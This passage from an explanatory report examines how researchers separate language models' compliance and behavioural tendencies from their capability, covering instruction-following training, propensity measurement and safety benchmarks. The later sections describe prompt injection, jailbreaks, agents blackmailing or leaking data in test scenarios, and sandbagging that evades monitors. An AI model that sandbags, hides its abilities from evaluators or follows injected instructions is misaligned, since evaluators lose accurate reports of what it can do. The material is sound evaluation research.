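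### Rewarding compliance

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 with GRPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm Fu and colleagues used, but rewarded the model for meeting constraints. GRPO samples several replies to a prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | GSM8K (mathematics) | MMLU (knowledge) | AlpacaEval (general quality) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
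| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded for constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 83.2 | 66.4 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded for constraints and quality | 86.1 | 30.0 | not reported | not reported | 31.6 |

Compliance rose a great deal on both tests, including IFBench, whose constraints were not in the training data. Mathematics and knowledge scores fell by only one or two points. Together with the MathIF experiments, this is good evidence that training can change compliance and capability separately. It also shows that reinforcement learning doesn't inherently damage compliance, because the effect reverses when the reward changes.

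The training lowered the general quality of the answers. A judge model that was given the prompts without their constraints preferred replies from before the training. The researchers then changed the reward for replies that met a constraint, adding a point if a separate reward model rated the reply highly and subtracting half a point if it didn't. This restored most of the quality but lost about three-quarters of the gain on IFBench, perhaps partly because this version had less training.

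The choice of training method mattered mostly for familiar constraints. With the same prompts and starting model, GRPO reached 90% on IFEval and DPO reached 80%, but on IFBench they scored 31% and 29%. This fits the earlier evidence that much of what models learn from such training is specific to the constraints they are trained on.

Newer reasoning models have improved at both compliance and capability. In Tripathi and colleagues' test, GPT-5 had the fewest violations and tied for the highest accuracy, while the older DeepSeek-R1 had 1,061 violations and 83% accuracy. The best models now score far higher on IFBench than GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in 2025, and models became much better at mathematics over the same period. Developers don't publish enough about their training to show how much of the improvement comes from rewarding compliance, but the results show that reasoning training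 doesn't always make models less compliant.

### Reasoning on and off

Some models can answer with or without written reasoning, so the two modes can be compared without changing the parameters. Senthil Kumar compared them in five Qwen3 models on IFEval. Reasoning lowered the prompt pass rates of all five, by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, though no single drop is large enough to rule out chance.

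The average change was small, but between 10% and 20% of prompts switched from pass to fail or from fail to pass. In the 14B model, reasoning changed 4.8% of prompts from fail to pass and 5.4% from pass to fail.

Senthil Kumar grouped the 25 types of constraint by how reasoning affected them. Reasoning raised the pass rate by an average of 5.3 points for "planning" constraints, such as a total word count or a set number of highlighted sections, where the model has to keep track of the whole reply. It lowered the pass rate by an average of 8.5 points for "precision" constraints, such as using no commas or ending with an exact phrase, where one stray character is enough to fail.

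Senthil Kumar formed the groups partly from the Qwen3 results, so those models were bound to show some difference of this kind. Four models in Tencent's Hunyuan family, which were not used to form the groups, provided a better test. Reasoning raised their pass rates on planning constraints by 11 to 20 points and lowered them on precision constraints by 5 to 10. Overall, three of the four did better with reasoning, and the fourth did equally well with or without it. Whether reasoning helps compliance on average therefore depends on the model and on the mix of constraints in the test.

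This may also explain some of the poor results on MathIF. Six of its nine kinds of constraint belong to the precision group, including those on commas, capital letters and exact endings. The same reasoning models might have scored better on a test with more word counts and required sections.

Reasoning also tends to change the length of the final answer, and a longer answer has more chances to include a forbidden comma. Among pairs of answers of similar length, reasoning lowered the precision pass rate by only about two points, so length seems to account for much of the overall effect. This comparison may understate the effect of reasoning because it leaves out the cases in which reasoning changed the length most.

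Failures on planning constraints seem to come from not applying the rule rather than from overlooking it. In the 39 cases where reasoning turned a success into a failure, the reasoning contained text especially relevant to the constraint, as judged by a model trained to match searches with passages. The sample is small, so the pattern may not hold.

Reasoning helped more in two other studies. It cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations from 1,202 to 1,094 in Tripathi and colleagues' business test, and it greatly improved compliance in Camassa and Shiller's conversations full of contrary examples. The model's main difficulty in those conversations was working out which instruction applied, and reasoning is well suited to that.

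### Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users sometimes tell a model how to reason, or not to reason at all. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied instructions not to reason in six models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and open-ended mathematics problems.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out steps in 99.9% of its answers to the open-ended problems with its reasoning mode switched off. The prompt allowed this, since in that condition it only asked for the final answer in a box. Compliance is better measured in the condition where the prompt said "Give the final answer directly without any reasoning".

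| Replies with visible reasoning | Reasoning mode off | Also told not to reason |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 5% | 0.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 46% | 5% |
| Open-ended problems | 99.7% | 62% |

On yes-or-no questions, the models nearly always followed the instruction to give only an answer, which shows that they could interpret it. On open-ended problems they mostly didn't follow it, and following it reduced accuracy. In the five models whose reasoning mode could be switched off completely, the instruction raised the share of answer-only replies from near zero to about 40%, and average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points.

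Models solve hard problems partly by writing out the steps, so an instruction to omit the steps makes them less capable. Lei and colleagues confirmed this by starting the model's reply with "The answer is" and an open box. In the four models they tested this way, accuracy fell from 84% to 33% on open-ended problems, but only from 84% to 75% on yes-or-no questions.

Instructions that only change the style of the reasoning shouldn't have the same drawback. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen et al., 2026) tested six of these, such as reasoning in capital letters, in another language or without commas. Qwen3-32B followed them 13% of the time.

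Their method corrects the model's reasoning at the first point where it breaks the instruction. If the model should reason in Chinese but starts in English, an editing program replaces the first word with a Chinese one and lets the model continue. The program repeats this until the reasoning complies. The model then learns only from the corrections, which average less than two tokens each. In the "offline" version, the researchers collect all the corrections beforehand, while in the "online" version they keep collecting new ones as the model improves.

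| Training of Qwen3-32B | Follows the six instructions | Follows three new instructions | Olympiad problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating its own corrected reasoning in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5 | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO, rewarded for compliance | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Offline corrections | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Online corrections | 97% | 34% | 59% |

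Online corrections raised compliance by 84 points with no clear loss in mathematics. Imitating GPT-5 raised compliance almost as much but lowered mathematics scores by 18 points, probably because the model had to adopt a style of reasoning unlike its own.

The online version followed new instructions, such as comparing two approaches before choosing one, only 34% of the time, so most of what it learned was specific to the six it was trained on. The mathematics tests left out the reasoning instructions, so the scores show that the model kept its ability, but not that it could solve olympiad problems while following an instruction such as reasoning in capital letters.

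In a further experiment, the model was trained to draft a reply, check it against the constraint and revise it. On IFEval prompts with one constraint, accuracy rose from 85% to 96% for constraint types used in training and fell from 93% to 91% for other types. The model detected and revised only 18% of the first drafts that broke a constraint, but 62% of those revisions succeeded. Most of the remaining failures came from not detecting the mistake, which is a lack of ability more than a reluctance to comply.

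### Which trade-offs are likely to last

If a different reward or training method removes most of a trade-off in the same model, the trade-off resulted from the developers' choices. This is true of the alignment tax in InstructGPT and the loss of mathematical ability from imitating GPT-5. It is probably also true of the fall in compliance after mathematics training. Rewarding a model only for correct answers doesn't train it to keep to a word limit, and a small extra reward prevented much of the fall in the one model where it was large.

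Other trade-offs come from the instruction itself. A recipe that never repeats a word will be less clear than an ordinary one, whatever reward is used in training. Developers can only decide whether compliance or quality should matter more, as Pyatkin and colleagues did when they added a reward for quality. Similarly, a model told to answer without reasoning will do worse on problems that it can solve only by writing out the steps. More capable models may solve more problems without those steps, in which case the loss in accuracy would shrink on today's problems and reappear on harder ones.

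The effect of reasoning on exact constraints is harder to classify. It appeared in all nine models that Senthil Kumar tested, but those models came from only two families, and much of the effect disappeared when answers were of similar length. Developers could probably reduce it by rewarding exact compliance in answers that follow long reasoning, though none of these studies tested this while measuring both kinds of constraint.

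## Estimating ability and tendency together

Factor analysis assumes that more of a trait always moves a test score in the same direction. That assumption suits ability, but a model can comply too much as well as too little, for example by inventing an answer because it was instructed to always give one. Researchers have adapted item response theory and signal detection theory to measure what a language model can do separately from what it tends to do.

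### Ability and difficulty

Item response theory predicts the result on each question, or item, instead of the total score. A common version is the two-parameter logistic model:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the language model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and the parameter a sets how sharply the probability of success rises with ability.

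If a is 1, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance on an item of difficulty 1, a 73% chance at difficulty 0 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. If a is 2, its chances at difficulties 0 and 3 become 88% and 2%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so researchers fix both by convention. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an ability estimate doesn't automatically carry over from one population to another. As with the psychological tests discussed earlier, carrying it over requires measurement invariance, among other conditions.

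*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that in this model, higher ability means a higher chance of success on every item. Success often doesn't rise steadily with a tendency in the same way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of choosing between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 (worth $15 on average) and a 1% chance of $500 (worth $5 on average). A very cautious agent takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both miss the best option. A curve that only rises or only falls with risk-taking therefore can't describe the chance of success.

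### A suitable range

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and θ now stands for the model's propensity. They multiply a curve that rises around l by one that falls around u:

P(success) = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here r is half the width of the range, (u − l) / 2, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, which makes the curves steeper for narrow ranges. For a range from −2 to 2 with a = 1, the chance of success is 100% at a propensity of 0, 90% at 1, 54% at 2 and 17% at 3. The chances are the same at −1, −2 and −3.

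The division and the steeper curves make success certain in the middle of the range and roughly 50% likely at its limits. Without them, a model in the middle of a range from −1 to 1 would succeed only 53% of the time. That rate would be too low for an easy item that leaves little room for bias. For example, a slight bias toward red could make a model choose a red pot with $100 over a blue pot with $101, while it would take a stronger bias to make it choose the red pot over a blue pot with $200. An unbiased model should get both choices right.

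If an item has no upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary logistic model with difficulty l, so ability is the special case in which there can't be too much of the trait.

The formula has no separate term for ability, so it predicts that success is certain in the middle of the range, however hard the task is. One could multiply it by an ordinary ability curve, but Romero-Alvarado and colleagues didn't fit a combined equation. They measured propensities on items easy enough that ability should hardly matter, and brought in ability at a later stage.

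Other researchers model compliance with a separate equation. *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a logistic regression to whether a model gave a valid "A" or "B", so format failures can be analysed separately from the choice between the two answers.

### How a model annotates the ranges

Item response theory normally estimates difficulty from the results of many test-takers. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues instead had GPT-4.1 read each item and work out its range from a written rubric, so they could measure one language model without reference to others.

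The rubric describes seven levels of a propensity, from −3 to +3, with examples. GPT-4.1 first identifies the option an unbiased agent would choose. It then works down from 0, checking whether an agent at each level would still choose that option more than half the time, and stops at the first level where the agent would not. It then does the same going up from 0.

In one item, a researcher can choose a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. GPT-4.1 gave this item a range of −1 to +3 on risk aversion. An agent with any degree of caution would correctly take the $500, as would a mildly risk-seeking one, but a strongly risk-seeking agent would gamble.

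The study covered four propensities, with 1,412 items in total: preferring red to blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and ultracrepidarianism, the tendency to give opinions on things one knows too little about. The researchers tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered without a system prompt and with seven system prompts that specified levels of the propensity from −3 to +3.

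The measured propensity usually followed the requested one. The correlation between them was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, but in only four of the 12 for extraversion. This is good evidence that the method detects changes in behaviour. The correlation is also a kind of compliance score, since a model can only get a high one by following the system prompt.

A model can have a high correlation without fully following the prompts. Llama 3.2, the smallest model, had a correlation of 0.95 on ultracrepidarianism, but its measured level stayed negative, rising only from −1.6 to −0.2. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say it may have resisted the prompts or been unable to follow them, which is the same ambiguity found in ordinary compliance tests.

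### Do propensities improve predictions?

The researchers tested whether propensities add anything to ability by training classifiers to predict which questions a model would get right. The basic classifier used annotations of how much a question required each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. Others also used the question's range for one or more propensities.

The main test paired 360 questions with passages, half of which didn't contain the answer. The models ran with system prompts that made them hesitant, neutral or overconfident. AUC measures how accurate the predictions were, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

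| System prompt | Abilities only | With ultracrepidarianism | With all four propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant (−2) | 0.686 | 0.703 | 0.689 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.673 | 0.689 | 0.693 |
| Overconfident (+2) | 0.670 | 0.689 | 0.689 |

Adding ultracrepidarianism improved predictions by just under 0.02 on average, with gains in 18 of the 27 published combinations of model and prompt. Adding the other three propensities didn't help consistently, which makes sense because colour preference has nothing to do with whether a passage contains an answer.

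The researchers also used six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and a law school admissions test, that were not designed to measure propensities. When the classifier had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, propensities raised the AUC by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On benchmarks the classifier had not seen, they raised the AUC by 0.019 (p = 0.007), and 10 of the 12 models showed a gain. That p-value treats the models as independent, but all 12 were tested on the same six benchmarks, so one unusual benchmark could have produced much of the gain.

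These results are weaker evidence for a measurable trait than they seem. As the study describes them, the extra features are the annotated ranges of the questions, not the propensity estimated for each model. On the main test, the classifier may mostly have used the range for ultracrepidarianism to identify questions that had no answer. That would improve its predictions even if the estimates of the models' propensities were uninformative.

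The ranges seem to contain more information than a single number. Replacing each range with its midpoint lowered the AUC on the main test by 0.009 to 0.017. A midpoint of 0 can mean either that only a perfectly neutral model will succeed or that the propensity doesn't matter.

### The October 2026 battery

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to 28 propensities, with a rubric and a bank of items for each. They include risk aversion, the need for power, the Big Five traits, and values such as tradition, but not compliance. Conscientiousness and conformity come closest, but their banks have only 72 and 48 items, compared with 420 for half of the propensities.

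GPT-4o wrote the 8,376 items, each with an intended range. GPT-5.1 then annotated them without seeing that range. It gave exactly the same range for 30.5% of the items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

The two agreement rates show that GPT-5.1 could usually tell which direction of bias an item tested, but not that it could judge how much bias the item tolerates. The items have only six intended ranges, in equal numbers. Three start at −3 and end at 0, +1 or +2, and the other three are their mirror images. An annotator that recognised only the direction, and always answered −3 to +1 or −1 to +3, would match a third of the items exactly and come within one level on all of them.

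No intended range has both limits inside the scale, so no single item is meant to detect both too much and too little of a propensity. The rubrics do include examples that cover both. In one, an agent with 50 files to process can do only 10 to avoid working with a partner, do its own 50, or do 90 to clear the partner's queue.

The researchers say they have no ground truth for the ranges, and they didn't use the battery to measure any AI system. The evidence on prediction still comes from the earlier study.

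### Too little and too much compliance

A compliance scale could run from −3, for a model that ignores instructions, to +3, for one that follows any instruction regardless of the consequences. The table applies the formula to three hypothetical items, with a = 1.

| Item | Suitable range | Model at −2 | Model at 0 | Model at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply in JSON | −1 or higher | 27% | 73% | 95% |
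| Told always to answer, but the passage has no answer | +1 or lower | 95% | 73% | 27% |
| Both in the same prompt | −1 to +1 | 7% | 100% | 7% |

The models at −2 and +2 would both average 61% on the first two items, so a single score would not distinguish the model that ignores the format from the one that invents answers.

The third item can't tell them apart either, because both nearly always fail it. *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (2026) finds that short questionnaires made up mostly of such items can get the direction of a trait wrong. This is a reason to use mainly one-sided items, as the battery does.

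The table also shows a flaw in the formula. The model at 0 is certain to pass a prompt with both difficulties but has only a 73% chance of passing a prompt with one. This happens because the formula makes success certain in the middle of any range with two limits.

In *The Compliance Trap*, Kumar (2026) tested the effect of prompts that forbid a model to decline. The 11 models, from eight developers, did 291 tasks, which included questions with no answer, ambiguous requests that called for clarification, and draft solutions to check for errors. For the questions, the added instruction was to answer each with a letter and not to refuse or claim insufficient information.

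Kumar set out to study threats to shut a model down. Threats alone made almost no difference, but the instruction significantly lowered accuracy in eight of the 11 models, even when the rest of the prompt was harmless.

| Model | Accuracy without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.4% | 57.5% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.3% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.1% | 62.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6% | 70.3% |
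| Gemma 3 27B | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.9% | 64.5% |

The smallest of the eight significant drops, for Gemma 3 27B (p = 0.015), could still be due to chance. Kumar ran each task three times and treated the runs as independent, which makes the p-values too low.

DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy dropped because it failed to decline unanswerable questions, not because it lost knowledge. With both the threat and the instruction in the prompt, its accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points on answerable questions but fell from 100% to 15.7% on unanswerable ones. The model could recognise a question with no answer, but it stopped acting on this when the prompt told it to.

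General capability doesn't explain which models were affected. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same accuracy without the instruction, but adding it lowered one model's accuracy by 27 points and the other's by 2. Across all 11 models, the correlation between accuracy without the instruction and the size of the drop is 0.44, but with so few models, this estimate is too uncertain to show a relationship.

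Kumar credits Anthropic's training for the resistance of its two models. The experiment can't establish this, because companies' models differ in many ways. Google's Gemma 2 2B didn't drop significantly either. Claude Sonnet 4.6's resistance was also incomplete, since its accuracy on ambiguous requests fell by 20 points under the threat and the instruction.

Whether these failures are excessive compliance depends on what the user wants. In an exam with no penalty for guessing, a model told to answer every question should guess. Kumar's scoring counts declining as correct even when the prompt forbids it, so the models marked as failing followed the prompt, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not. Whoever writes the rubric therefore has to set the upper limit of the suitable range by judging which instructions deserve to be followed.

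### Telling cases apart and being ready to act

Signal detection theory estimates an ability and a tendency from the same set of answers. It uses the hit rate H, such as how often a model declines unanswerable questions, and the false-alarm rate F, how often it declines answerable ones:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A model that declines 84% of unanswerable questions and 16% of answerable ones has a sensitivity of 2 and a criterion of 0. A model that declines 50% of unanswerable questions and 2.3% of answerable ones also has a sensitivity of 2, but its criterion is 1. The two models distinguish unanswerable from answerable questions equally well, but the second has a weaker tendency to decline.

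Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applied this idea to 44 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They asked each model whether it would be wise to use a tool in a particular situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A rule calculates how much the tool would help, and a logistic curve relates this to how often the model says yes. The slope of the curve measures sensitivity, and the point where it crosses 50% is the criterion.

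Sensitivity behaved like a capability, since it generally rose with model size within a family. The criterion depended much less on size. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first was biased toward answering no and the second toward answering yes.

The researchers also added a direction to a model's activations to make it readier to act, then trained the original model to imitate the altered version. In four models, this moved the criterion with no significant change in sensitivity, which is good evidence that training can change a tendency separately from the ability to judge when to act. But readiness to use a tool isn't the same as compliance. Also, in four of the 16 models tested for a preference for the word "No", that preference explained most of the apparent reluctance.

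### Do the estimates hold in other settings?

An estimate of a model's tendency is useful only if it predicts behaviour outside the test that produced it. In Dong and colleagues' study, a model's sensitivity (its ability) on the tool questions predicted its sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks, but its criterion (its tendency) did not consistently predict its criterion elsewhere. Tendency therefore seems to depend more on the setting than ability does.

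The setting in which a model is tested includes its system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under eight kinds of system prompt. They counted refusing an unsafe request as a hit and refusing a safe one as a false alarm. After accounting for differences between models and in how specific the prompts were, the kind of prompt explained 29% of the remaining variance in the criterion (the tendency to refuse) but only 8% in sensitivity (the ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones). All 13 models had a stronger tendency to refuse with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering.

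Differences between models were still much larger than the effect of the prompts, in both criterion and sensitivity. So a model can have a characteristic tendency even though prompts shift it. The comparison is less reliable for the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra, because the researchers tested them on only 28 to 30 requests each.

Errors in the annotations could also make estimates disagree between settings. If GPT-4.1 places the limits too high for one kind of task, every model will seem to have a higher propensity there. Dong and colleagues used language models to annotate what their tools do, so they checked for a similar problem. When they altered the annotations until a quarter of the correct answers changed, the evaluated models kept their ranking on both measures. The battery's ranges would need a similar test, along with human judgements of how much bias each item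 tolerates.

Some estimates fail simply because a model's answers all point the same way. We can then tell from the items that its propensity lies beyond a certain level, but not how far beyond. With the most hesitant system prompt, for example, o1's estimated ultracrepidarianism was −13.7, on a scale meant to run from −3 to +3, with a standard error of 393. Measuring extreme compliance would therefore require items that even a very obedient model sometimes gets right.

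## What separability implies for safety evaluation

Safety evaluators want to know how much harm a model could do and how likely it is to do it, but many of their tests combine the two in one score. A model may do well on a safety test because it refuses to cause harm or because it is too weak to cause any. It may do badly on a test of dangerous abilities because it lacks them or because it didn't try.

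### Safety tests that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. It used the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capability score was its value on the first principal component of the results, which accounted for 71% of the variance.

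They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. They reversed some safety scores so that a higher score always meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
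| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversations that a judge model rates highly | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
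| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so the first four safety tests tracked capability at least as closely as a typical capability test does. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied have this problem. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a bigger model and then present the result as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

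One of these benchmarks was GPQA, a graduate-level science test that researchers had used to study how people could supervise systems with more expertise than their supervisors. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.78 with capability.

ETHICS tests whether a model recognises what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to correlate with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not. They also warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlation, because their results often contradicted plausible arguments made in advance.

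MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, come closest to measuring compliance. Ren and colleagues treat both as tests of how well models follow people's goals. Scores on the two benchmarks correlated with capability at 0.79 and 0.62, respectively. Ren and colleagues conclude that many proposed differences between alignment and capability are "distinctions without a difference".

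That claim is stronger than the data support. Scores on these tests, like the InstructGPT ratings, also depend on whether replies are correct and well written, so they would rise with capability even if compliance did not.

The weaker correlations are uncertain. Discrim-Eval's observed correlation with capability is 0.33, but with only 26 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.06 to 0.64, so the true correlation could be near zero or fairly strong. The high correlations are more certain, with an interval of about 0.63 to 0.92 for ETHICS. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so any of these correlations may be different for newer models.

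### A trade-off that disappeared

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, July 2026) examines whether four safety benchmarks for AI agents can be used interchangeably. R-Judge has a model label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks the user requests.

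Across 18 models, safety on AgentHarm had almost no correlation (+0.02) with the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly on R-Judge. The correlation was −0.64 for the first seven models, which would have been easy to explain as a trade-off in which models that refuse harmful tasks also tend to flag harmless records as unsafe.

Chance could easily have produced the first result. Wang and colleagues repeatedly drew seven models at random from the 18 and found a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, in a quarter of the draws. Even the correlation across all 18 models is unstable. Leaving out one developer's models gives values from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

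They also declined to infer a general safety factor. Parallel analysis retained no factors, but a sample of 18 models is too small to rule one out. The published scores for InjecAgent and AgentHarm correlate at about −0.24, which is also indistinguishable from zero. The choice of benchmark does matter when comparing these 18 models. Llama 3.1 8B was the safest on AgentHarm and the second worst on InjecAgent.

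The standard R-Judge score, called F1, has a more basic flaw. It combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A model with no sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, can raise its F1 by answering "unsafe" more often.

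Wang and colleagues also measured general knowledge by averaging standardised scores on MMLU and GPQA. Models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but behaved worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information (−0.44, with 21 models). The second correlation shrank to −0.16 after the researchers added 19 newer models. The confidence interval for the change includes zero, so it isn't clear whether the newer models are different or the first figure was partly chance.

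The evidence is better for a narrower tendency. After adjustment for knowledge, safety on AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so models seem to differ fairly consistently in this respect. The adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks was only 0.13.

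### Should evaluators subtract capability?

To adjust for capability, Wang and colleagues converted all the scores to ranks, used regression to remove the part that knowledge predicted, and correlated what was left. Whether this adjustment makes sense depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

Safe behaviour often takes skill. An agent can't ignore a hidden instruction that it fails to recognise as an attack. Suppose one model leaks data in 5% of attacks and a weaker one in 15%, and capability fully explains the difference. Their scores would be the same once adjusted for capability, but anyone choosing an agent to read their email should pick the first model, so the unadjusted score is better for that decision.

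A comparison that adjusts for capability is more useful for judging whether a safety method works, because otherwise a developer could take credit for an improvement that came from a larger model. The cleanest way to adjust is to compare the same model before and after the safety training. Ren and colleagues doubt that a rule requiring such comparisons would last, since researchers have dropped similar rules once a benchmark became popular.

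The opposite problem arises when causing harm takes skill. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Its harm score is roughly a product:

harm score = share of tasks attempted × average share completed when attempted

For example, suppose model A attempts 80% of the harmful tasks and completes 25% of the work on each, while model B attempts 25% of the tasks and completes 80% of the work on each. Both have a harm score of 20%, so both get a safety score of 0.80, even though A attempts harmful tasks far more often.

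It isn't clear how much failed attempts affect the published AgentHarm safety scores. If they explained most of the differences in safety, weaker models should look clearly safer, but across the 18 models the scores correlate with GPQA at only about 0.1. However, stronger models could also refuse more often, which would partly offset the effect of failed attempts.

Regression on a knowledge score can't separate attempts from failures like these. It removes an average effect of knowledge, but the skill that matters here is using tools over many steps, which MMLU and GPQA don't test. Counting attempts and completions separately would solve the problem. AgentHarm's scoring program already records refusals, but the main score doesn't use them.

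Ren and colleagues recommend building the adjustment into the benchmark, using calibration as their example. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, one common measure, is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so a lower score is better.

| Model | Calibration error | Brier score |
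|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time, always 60% confident | 0 | 0.24 |
| Right 90% of the time, always 90% confident | 0 | 0.09 |
| Right 90% of the time, always 100% confident | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The overconfident model in the last row has a much better Brier score than the perfectly calibrated one in the first row because it is more accurate. Among the chat models, accuracy correlated at 0.96 with performance on the Brier score and at 0.20 with performance on a direct measure of calibration error. Farajidizaji and Raina use a similar idea in their failure rate, which counts only the questions a model can already answer.

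There is some evidence that models of similar capability differ in safety. Llama 3.1 70B has a safety score of 0.78 on AgentHarm and Llama 3.3 70B has 0.39, although they are the same size and within four points of each other on GPQA. In the larger sample of about 40 models, after adjusting for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the remaining variation in avoiding blackmail and leaks, and 57% in resisting jailbreaks. Some of that would arise by chance because there are only a few models per developer. Developers' models also differ in agentic skill, which the adjustment leaves out.

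### Capability tests assume that the model tries

A model can lose marks by not trying or by ignoring the required format, so its capability score is only a lower limit on what it can do, unless lucky guesses or memorised answers have raised the score.

A score that is too low on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer than it is. A developer that adds safeguards only above a certain score could then leave them out when they are needed.

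Formatting alone can cause large errors, as Lim and Lim found when they tested different answer labels. In the agent-safety audit, the share of usable replies on InjecAgent ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. Wang and colleagues excluded Qwen3-32B from R-Judge because the program couldn't read 21% of its output.

Evaluators can deal with much of this by reporting unusable replies separately and calculating the best and worst cases, as Wang and colleagues did. Suppose that only 38.7% of a model's replies are usable and that attacks succeed in 10% of those. The true success rate would be about 4% if every unusable reply were safe and 65% if every one were a successful attack, a range so wide that the test has hardly measured the model's safety.

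A model that doesn't try is harder to detect than one that breaks the format. Researchers say a model is sandbagging when it deliberately performs below its ability. A model counts as sandbagging if it would do better on the same questions when it didn't treat them as a test. As with Harding and Sharadin's definition of trying, this doesn't require anything like human intentions.

To check whether a model has an ability it isn't showing, evaluators can apply the rule from the Codex paper and see whether a better prompt or a little fine-tuning brings the ability out on test questions that the fine-tuning didn't include. They can also compare results on related tests, since a model that writes excellent software but fails simple security exercises deserves a closer look.

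A score well below chance can also show that a model knows some of the answers. Guessing on 200 four-option questions yields about 50 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about six. A model that gets only 20 right must be using some knowledge of the answers to avoid them. This check only catches crude cases, because a model that deliberately answers at random scores about the same as one that knows nothing.

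Evaluators also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but this has become less dependable. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's system card (its report on a model's tests and risks) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, says OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it" if the model tried to sandbag covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that the model was already sandbagging on safety-related tasks, but his concern doesn't show that it was.

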